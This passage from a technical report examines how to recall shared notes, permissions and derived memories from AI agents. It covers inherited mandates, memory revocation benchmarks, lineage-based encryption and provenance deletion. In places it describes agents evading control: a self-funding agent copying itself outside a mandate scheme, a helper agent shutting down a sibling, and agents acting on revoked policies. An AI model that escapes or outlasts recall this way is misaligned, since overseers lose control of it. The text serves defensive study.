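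None of L3M's main computer-checked proofs covers retirement, so the claim that it reaches every descendant rests on the description of the software.

### Inherited limits and freezing in ERC-8370

*ERC-8370*, the 2026 Inheritable Agent Mandates proposal, applies a similar idea to agents that hold money on Ethereum. Each agent has a mandate with a spending cap, an expiry date, a list of permitted payees and a limit on how many generations may follow. The mandate is part of the agent's identity, so if an agent edits its mandate, anyone who checks will see a different agent.

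A child's mandate must be at least as strict as its parent's in every clause. If parent A may pay ten suppliers until December, child B may be allowed to pay some or all of those ten until December or earlier, but no others.

A guardian, here the wholesaler, can freeze an agent. Before a payment, a program called an execution gate checks the paying agent and all its ancestors, so freezing A also blocks payments by its descendant B. As with the lineage cuts in Zhu and Wang's ledger, the wholesaler doesn't have to find the descendants first.

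The prototype runs on a test network. In five transactions, the gate accepted an approved payment, and refused one with a forged approval and one that the agent had approved itself. It also accepted a return of unspent money to the parent, and refused a return that was too large by the smallest unit of the currency. The developer acknowledges that they also created the approving party, so nobody has yet tested the gate with an independent approver. The check on returned money has no equivalent for memory, because C can send a note back and still keep a copy.

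The developer later gave the program's source code to AI models from four companies, asked them to propose attacks, and ran each attack on the program or a local copy. *ERC-8370*'s discussion thread reports two faults. Under a root limit of 100 units, three generations together reached 300, because each child started a fresh count of what it had passed on. The other fault directly affects recall. The mandate has a setting that should stop an agent unless its guardian renews it. The program stored this setting and passed it to children but never checked it, and had no function for renewal.

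To solve this problem, the developer suggests fixing the length and number of renewal periods when an agent starts. If B gets twelve periods of 30 days, the wholesaler decides before each one whether B continues, and B stops after 360 days at the latest. The wholesaler can then recall B by doing nothing, even if it has lost contact with B. The danger is that B also stops if the wholesaler forgets to renew it or loses its key. The developer hasn't settled whether a child could outlast its parent when their periods end on different days.

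According to *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026), the related proposal ERC-8226 lets somebody grant a limited mandate to one agent and freeze it later. Forks don't inherit the mandate, so B starts with no authority. The wholesaler has nothing to recall from B, but must approve it separately before it can work.

*ERC-8370*'s developer admits that an agent writing its own code and paying its own expenses could start a copy on a blockchain outside the scheme. Sellers that use the gate would refuse the copy's payments, but other sellers might accept them.

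### Enforcing a recall against an unwilling recipient

Suppose the contract ends in January and the haulage company would rather keep the notes. The wholesaler has a signed clause and some of the controls above, and concludes that it can make C stop. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The haulage company accepted the clause.
2. It receives the recall notice and can tell that the notice is genuine.
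3. C can't use the notes without passing a control that the haulage company is unable to bypass.
4. Nobody at the haulage company has a readable copy outside that control.

The two companies can satisfy the first premise with a second signature on the manifest, and the second premise with a signed notice in a log that both watch. The third premise holds for notes that only the escrow company can decrypt, but not for expiry dates, tokens or revocation lists, which all depend on the haulage company's own software.

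The fourth premise fails once C opens a note in software that its operator controls, because the operator can save the text. Running C in a hardware enclave could help. The escrow company would release the notes only to an enclave with approved code, where the haulage company couldn't read them. But C still has to send lorries to the delivery addresses, and a dispatcher who sees one leave for Lund every Tuesday can write down the delivery day. A recall can't erase that record.

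So the claim is true of future access and false of text that C has already read:

| What C has | What the wholesaler can do without C's cooperation |
|---|---|
| Notes that the wholesaler hasn't sent | Keep them |
| Encrypted notes that C hasn't opened | Have the escrow company refuse to decrypt them |
| A login to the wholesaler's own database | Close it |
| Permission to order on the wholesaler's account | Tell suppliers to refuse C's orders |
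| Notes that C has opened and saved | Nothing technical |
| Summaries that C has written from them | Nothing technical |

Eisenach and colleagues outline an accounting method that could at least limit the uncertainty about what C has kept. They haven't built it, and they intended it for leaks rather than recalls. It counts sensitive data when an agent reads it, because afterwards nobody can tell which parts of the agent's output came from it. In the example, the reasoning is:

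```
I(notes; output) ≤ I(notes; state) ≤ 8 × bytes read
```

Here I is the information, in bits, that one thing carries about another, and the state is everything C remembers. If C had opened 2,000 bytes of a 50,000-byte section before the recall, it could have kept at most 2,000 bytes of information, however many summaries it wrote. The escrow company would have to count the bytes opened, since C's operator could falsify its own figures. The count also doesn't measure importance, and a detail as short as the three-character gate code at Lund's warehouse can matter.

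The wholesaler would have to rely on the courts for the notes C has opened. It would need evidence that C still uses them, and the haulage company could reply that its drivers know Lund's delivery day from going there.

### Who should hold the right

*governing the stay not just the entry*, a blog post on agents' mandates, gives the right of revocation to whoever granted the mandate and to administrators they appoint, but not to the agent. The clause for C follows this rule by naming the wholesaler as the holder. If A held the right, anyone who tricked A could cut off C, and so could a fork with a copy of A's key. The wholesaler may also retire A before March, and then nobody could use the right.

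Whoever steals the holder's key can recall everything at once. *ERC-8370* assumes that a stolen guardian key gives the thief total control and recommends requiring several keys, although its prototype has only one. The wholesaler could give keys to three managers and require any two of them to sign a recall. A thief would then need two keys, but an urgent recall would be delayed if two of the managers were on holiday.

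Software that accepts a recall must also check who sent it. In Cai and colleagues' model, only an agent's direct parent or the main agent may shut it down by default. OpenClaw didn't enforce such a rule, and a helper agent was able to shut down another helper with the same parent.

Pidlisnyi makes revocation irreversible. That stops a thief from restoring a permission that the wholesaler has withdrawn, but if the thief revokes a permission, the wholesaler has to grant it again. Deleted notes may be harder to replace. The clause for C therefore requires C to stop using the notes within 24 hours but has its operator wait 30 days before deleting them, which leaves time to discover a false recall.

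The rightful holder can misuse a recall too. During an argument over prices, the wholesaler could threaten to withdraw the notes the week before Christmas. It could also use a recall to destroy evidence. If C has paid the false unloading fee to account 4471, the wholesaler might recall the note that caused the payment, and the haulage company would lose its best proof of who supplied the note. The haulage company should insist on a list of permitted reasons and on keeping a sealed copy for disputes. A neutral party may have to store that copy, because it would make it easier for the haulage company to keep using the notes in secret.

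### When others rely on the successor

Suppose the wholesaler recalls B in December, when B has 40 open orders. If B ran on L3M, retirement would delete its grant, and B could not confirm or cancel the orders. Its suppliers had no say in the recall clause and may not know about it. The wholesaler should therefore assign the orders to another agent before the recall and tell the suppliers which one.

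But if somebody has stolen B's key, waiting for an orderly transfer could be expensive. The clause could require an immediate stop in cases of theft or tampering and a month's notice in all others. During that month, B might finish existing orders without placing new ones. The suppliers would have to rely on the wholesaler to tell them which case applied, unless the clause named an outsider to decide.

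The haulage company's subcontractors could be in a similar position if they plan their routes from C's notes. Deleting a note about Lund's delivery day would leave them without a delivery day to plan around. If the note is merely out of date, the wholesaler would do better to send a signed correction than to recall it.

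## Whether a recall reaches copies and derived memories

Suppose the wholesaler recalls a single note and the haulage company is happy to comply. The note gives the gate code at Lund's warehouse, aB7. C has used it for three months, and by now the code is in six places:

| Place | What it contains | After C deletes the original note |
|---|---|---|
| Original entry | The note as A sent it | Gone |
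| Search index | An embedding of the note, which is a list of numbers that lets software search by meaning | May remain in the index file |
| Daily summary | "Collected 12 pallets from Lund, gate code aB7" | Remains |
| Profile of Lund, written from the summary | "Code aB7, closed on Fridays" | Remains |
| Last night's backup | Copies of all four | Remains |
| Agent E, a fork of C | Copies of all four | Remains |

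C has to remove the note plus everything derived from it, whether directly or through other entries:

```
removal set of x = {x} ∪ {every entry that has x among its ancestors}
```

For the gate code, the set contains the note, its embedding, the summary and the profile. The backup and E hold further copies of these four. The haulage company therefore has to work out what is in the set and then reach every copy.

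*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) compares an agent that never saw some information with one that saw it and then deleted the source record. A model could still recover the information from an entry derived from that record. Deleting the derived entries too prevents this, but the benchmark has a complete record of which entries came from which, and a real agent may not.

Searching for the remaining entries by their content is unreliable. One of C's notes might mention that Lund shares a yard with a sawmill, and another might give the code for the sawmill's yard. A search for "Lund gate code" could miss both, yet together they reveal the code. *MemCut* (2026) measured how much remained recoverable after a cleanup. Facts that depend on such a chain were the most recoverable kind in 12 of 16 configurations.

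*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes first withdrawing all derived entries, then restoring repaired versions once they pass a check and the entries they depend on are available again. Ding and colleagues point out that this requires a record of which entry came from which, and that agents often destroy this record when they summarise. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, lists as an open question how reliably a deletion can be carried through to derived entries.

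### Marking a note as withdrawn

Under the recall clause, C stops using the note within 24 hours, but its operator waits 30 days before deleting it. During that month the note is still in C's store, marked as withdrawn, and C's software has to check for the mark and skip the note.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) do this. For each of nine scenarios, they put an old policy and its replacement into the store. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one forbade it. An agent then asked an ordinary question, read what the store returned, and chose between a safe action and the unsafe one that the old policy allowed. They used nine models and ran each combination ten times.

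In some runs, the store contained the old policy with a mark showing that it was no longer valid. In others, the system received ordinary text about the policy change and had to detect the change itself.

With the explicit mark, Graphiti still returned the old policy every time and ranked it above the current one, as did mem0 after Shen and colleagues changed one setting. Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0. Langmem and cognee didn't return the old policy because they had deleted it. With ordinary text, langmem, cognee and mem0 never recorded the revocation. Graphiti recorded it in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep doesn't return the mark to the software that queries it.

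None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. Shen and colleagues conclude that none enforces it by default, but that is slightly too strong, because mem0's default setting withheld every policy that had an explicit mark. It failed when it had to detect the change from ordinary text.

They also compared six conditions on the two systems that returned marked policies:

| Defence | Trials with an unsafe action |
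|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Tell the model to ignore superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Remove marked records before the model reads them | 0% |
| Remove marked records and also instruct the model | 0% |
| Shen and colleagues' guard | 0% |

The instruction helps so little because the model receives the text of each memory without its mark, so it has to guess which policy is current. The check on actions did better than it would in practice because Shen and colleagues gave it the text of the revoked policies.

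Their guard is a program between the agent and the store. It removes marked records, then withholds the older of any two records that contradict each other. An early version judged age by the order of the search results, which reflects relevance, not age. On a store that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy, kept the revoked one, and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The present version keeps both records when it can't determine which is older, and reports the conflict.

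When the stores had only ordinary text to work from, the guard prevented all unsafe actions with mem0 and reduced them from 364 to 315 of 810 with Zep. With cognee and Graphiti, agents did slightly worse than with no defence. Across the six configurations, the guard also withheld 22 of the 132 current records. Comparing records wouldn't help with the gate code, because a recalled note may have no replacement to contradict it, so C would depend entirely on the mark.

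The mark also doesn't pass to what an agent writes afterwards. In another test on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took runs in which an agent had followed the revoked policy and saved its decision as an explicit new record. Removing marked records left this record in place because it had no mark. Later agents then took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs, even with the filter that had previously kept the rate at 0%. When the decision went through Graphiti's normal process for adding memories, the system kept only 22 of 358 as current records, and the rate was 8% to 13%. If C writes "used code aB7 at Lund, gate opened" in its work log, the haulage company has to recall that entry too.

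### Whether an agent's own notes are enough

A recall can also remove permissions that depend on the recalled one. Suppose a subcontractor may use A's notes because C shared them. If the wholesaler recalls the notes from C, the subcontractor also loses access, unless it has its own agreement with the wholesaler. The subcontractor has the same access before the recall either way, so a summary such as "the subcontractor may read the notes" doesn't show whether it should keep access afterwards.

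*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of histories like these. Both histories in a pair have the same current permissions and the same later revocation, but the right answer afterwards is yes in one and no in the other. An agent scores only if it gets both right. The paper also proves that the number of such histories grows very quickly. With ten agents under one owner, at least 2⁴⁵ histories can leave everyone with the same access today but require different decisions after later revocations, so a system that must always answer correctly needs at least 45 bits to tell them apart.

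To test whether models can keep adequate notes, Choi and colleagues gave them events in batches of eight. After each batch, the model rewrote its notes within a limit of 1,024 tokens and lost access to the events themselves. It then had to apply a new revocation. Other runs used an exact ledger of permissions or the full history instead:

| What the model used | Qwen, pairs correct | Gemma, pairs correct |
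|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |
| The full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| An exact ledger | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact ledger always fitted within the limit, so the limit didn't cause the errors. Some notes recorded a permission but left out the earlier one it depended on. Other notes were adequate, but the model still answered wrongly. With permissions that expire, Gemma's notes passed the checks for 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. The comparison between the ledger and the notes isn't perfectly fair, because the prompts described the ledger as complete but warned that the notes might have gaps.

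These tests cover permissions, not recalled facts, but C's operator would still be unwise to let C's own notes decide who loses access. In another experiment, a program outside the model checked each proposed action against a trusted ledger and blocked all eight unauthorised attempts, all of which went through without the program.

### Keys that follow the lineage

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) presents LinEra, a prototype that encrypts every memory with a key computed from the keys of the memories it was derived from. Making one memory's key impossible to compute then makes all memories derived from it unreadable, including copies that nobody has found.

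The software first has to record what each memory came from. Ameur and colleagues define a "sound rule", under which a new memory's parents are everything in the model's prompt when it wrote that memory. This is cautious, but it includes memories that the model ignored. Giving every retrieved memory full weight in MemLineage has the same effect.

Their example is a user called Alice, who tells her assistant on Monday that her new door code is 74200. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact about the code. On Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. If Alice sent one other message on Monday, the keys are, in simplified form:

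```
message with the code   k_s = F(S, s)
other Monday message    k_m = F(S, m)
Monday's summary        k_r = HKDF(k_s, k_m, F(S, r))
fact about the code     k_f = HKDF(k_s, k_m, F(S, f))
weekly profile          k_w = HKDF(k_r, F(S, w))
```

S is the store's secret, and F computes a separate value from it for each memory. When Alice asks the assistant to forget her message, LinEra changes S so that nobody can compute F(S, s) from it. The key k_s depends on that value, k_r and k_f depend on k_s, and k_w depends on k_r, so all four memories become unreadable. The other Monday message keeps its key.

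Changing S in this way is called puncturing, and it relies on a tree of secret seeds. Hashing a seed with a 0 or a 1 in front gives the two seeds below it. In a small tree with eight memories, the lowest level has seeds 000 to 111, and the top seed is enough to compute them all:

```
                    top
              /             \
           0                   1
        /     \             /     \
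      00       01         10       11
     /  \     /  \       /  \     /  \
   000  001 010  011   100  101 110  111
```

To forget memory 010, the software stores seeds 00, 011 and 1, then deletes the top seed and seeds 0, 01 and 010. It can still derive every other seed on the lowest level from the three stored seeds, but not 010, because hashing works only downwards. LinEra uses 32 levels, so forgetting one memory adds at most 32 seeds of 40 bytes each, or 1,280 bytes.

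The scheme is forward-secure, so a thief who obtains every file the store has ever written, along with the current S, can't read what the user forgot earlier unless the thief also copied S before the puncture. The search index gets the same protection, because LinEra encrypts embeddings in groups with a key that depends on every memory in the group. When the user forgets one of those memories, LinEra rebuilds the group without it.

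### What survived and what it cost

Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations from LoCoMo, a public benchmark, and had a 7-billion-parameter model write the memory. After forgetting the 71 messages, they played an attacker with every file and the current keys, who looked for each secret or for a derived memory that revealed its topic:

| Method | Secrets or topics recovered |
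|---|---|
| Delete the message from the database | 70 of 71 |
| A separate key for each memory | 67 of 71 |
| LinEra, with parents chosen by similarity | 13 of 71 |
| LinEra, with the sound rule | 0 of 71 |

Separate keys did badly because the model had copied 60 of the secrets word for word into other memories, and those memories kept their own keys. When LinEra recorded only the most similar memories as parents, it missed some links. All 13 leaks in that row revealed only a secret's topic.

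The sound rule's protection has a price. If a memory has f source messages behind it and the user forgets a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. When the user forgets 1% of messages, a memory with four messages behind it has a 96% chance of surviving, and one with 100 has a 37% chance. A model that summarises whole conversations and also reads older summaries easily goes beyond 100:

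| | Whole-conversation summaries | Facts from four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of source messages | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Derived memories lost after forgetting 1% | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Derived memories lost after forgetting 10% | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rewriting lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

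The answer score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match. It covers only questions that the remaining messages can answer. After 1% of the messages were removed, rewriting the lost summaries from the rest took 19 minutes on one graphics card. These results suggest that C's operator should have C write short notes, each based on a few messages. Such notes also gave better answers before any messages were removed.

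With LinEra's encryption, forgetting one message in a store of a million memories took about nine milliseconds. But adding LinEra to existing software can cause it to lose most of its memories. The open-source mem0 gives its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts, so every fact has many parents. In a trial with 60 messages, forgetting those that contained secrets left only 3 of 130 memories. Without LinEra, mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, but six secrets remained in its history file.

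These tests used open models with at most 7 billion parameters. Larger models may copy secrets more or less often, which would change how much leaks without LinEra, but the proof behind the sound rule applies to any model.

Ameur and colleagues go further and argue that an operator could show that no key for the forgotten memory exists anywhere. LinEra doesn't support that claim, because an operator can copy S onto a memory stick before the puncture, and no outsider can check that it didn't. Even an honest haulage company could keep a copy by accident if its nightly backup includes S. The company also has to puncture E's copy of S, because otherwise E can still decrypt everything that C had at the time of the fork. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping S in a hardware security module, which would help with both problems.

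### Deleting merged entries whole

OpenClaw's developers chose a simpler method that doesn't use lineage-based encryption. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), accepted on 25 August, has the software record which conversations each memory came from. The software periodically merges related memories in a process called dreaming. A merged entry keeps a record of all the sources of the memories it combines, and if the user asks the software to forget any one of those sources, it deletes the whole entry.

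Suppose C runs on OpenClaw and has merged the gate code with two things it learned from its own drivers:

| Entry | Sources |
|---|---|
| "Lund's gate code is aB7" | Conversation 1, in which C received A's notes |
| "Lund has a forklift on site" | Conversation 2 |
| "Ask for Karin at Lund" | Conversation 3 |
| Merged: "Lund: code aB7, forklift on site, ask for Karin" | Conversations 1, 2 and 3 |

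If the haulage company forgets conversation 1, C loses the whole merged entry, including the details about the forklift and Karin, which have nothing to do with A. The plan rules out having a model cut only the code from the merged text, because the model could easily leave a trace of it or damage the rest. The command also works on whole conversations, so if A's notes all arrived in conversation 1, recalling one of them removes every tracked entry that draws on any of the others.

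The loss grows with the number of sources. If each merged entry draws on five conversations chosen at random from C's last hundred, forgetting one conversation deletes about 5% of the entries, and forgetting ten deletes roughly 40%.

OpenClaw has begun to implement the plan. The release notes for *v2026.8.1* list the source records and a command, `openclaw memory forget`, that uses them. The command can preview deletions, and it records each forgotten conversation so that later indexing and dreaming don't bring it back. The plan suggests rerunning the merging process to rebuild what the remaining conversations support, but OpenClaw's user documentation, *Memory provenance and deletion*, doesn't guarantee this.

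The records also have gaps. According to the plan, the model that merges entries lists the ones it combined, and ordinary code then joins their sources. If the model uses a detail from an entry it didn't list, the merged entry will probably lack that source. Notes that C writes directly into a memory file have no entry-level sources. For those, the command lists the files for someone to review and does not change untracked paraphrases.

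According to OpenClaw, the command also doesn't delete the original conversations, exports or external backups, and users must repeat it for every agent. The haulage company therefore has to run it separately for E. If the company later restores C's entire database from a backup made before the recall, the restore brings back the note and removes the record that C should forget it. In LinEra, restored copies stay unreadable if the backup didn't include S. According to OpenClaw, its own records don't establish cryptographic erasure.

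### Permanent logs and the duty to delete

Nobody can remove an entry from a transparency log unnoticed. If the wholesaler put the text of A's notes into one, a recall couldn't remove that text without breaking the log. Ding and colleagues describe this as a direct conflict, since the property that makes a log useful to an auditor also prevents deletion.

The wholesaler can avoid most of the conflict by logging only a salted hash and keeping the note elsewhere:

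```
public log:     SHA-256(salt || "Lund's gate code is aB7")
private store:  the salt and the note
```

To carry out a recall, both companies delete the note and its salt. The hash stays, so the log still passes all its consistency checks. The salt is needed because a three-character code would be easy to guess from an unsalted hash.

The recall still depends on deleting every copy of the note and the salt, and C may have passed both to a subcontractor. The log also still shows that A recorded something at a particular time, and perhaps that C received it. LinEra similarly leaves the links between memories readable, so a thief can see that a forgotten message had four descendants but not what they contained.

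Deleting the note and salt also weakens the log as evidence, because neither company can then show what the hash stood for. If the haulage company keeps a sealed copy for disputes, the note still exists, so the companies have to choose between erasing the note and being able to prove what it said.

### Outside C's memory

Even a complete removal set covers only entries the software has recorded. If C emailed the gate code to a driver or exported its profile of Lund as a spreadsheet, neither copy has a link back to A's note. C may also have learned the same code directly from Lund. LinEra would treat Lund's message as a separate source and keep it, which seems right because the wholesaler can only recall what A passed on.

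Deletion also can't undo actions C has already taken, such as collecting twelve pallets, and restoring C to an earlier state might make it order the same collection again. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent restarted from a saved state can repeat earlier requests in slightly different words, so outside services treat them as new. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey have any way to roll an agent back.

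A recall is hardest when a model has been trained on the memory. Suppose the haulage company used three months of C's conversations to fine-tune its own model, including the one with A's notes. The code may now influence the model's weights, which have no separate entry to delete and no parent links to follow. The guarantee from Ameur and colleagues does not cover weights. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen training data, but Ding and colleagues cite work in which a reworded question recovered what a model had supposedly unlearned. They also cite evidence that a dishonest provider can keep the data's influence and still pass a test for its removal. The surest remedy is to retrain the model from a version that was not trained on the notes, which the haulage company can do only if it kept that version and a record of the data it added later.
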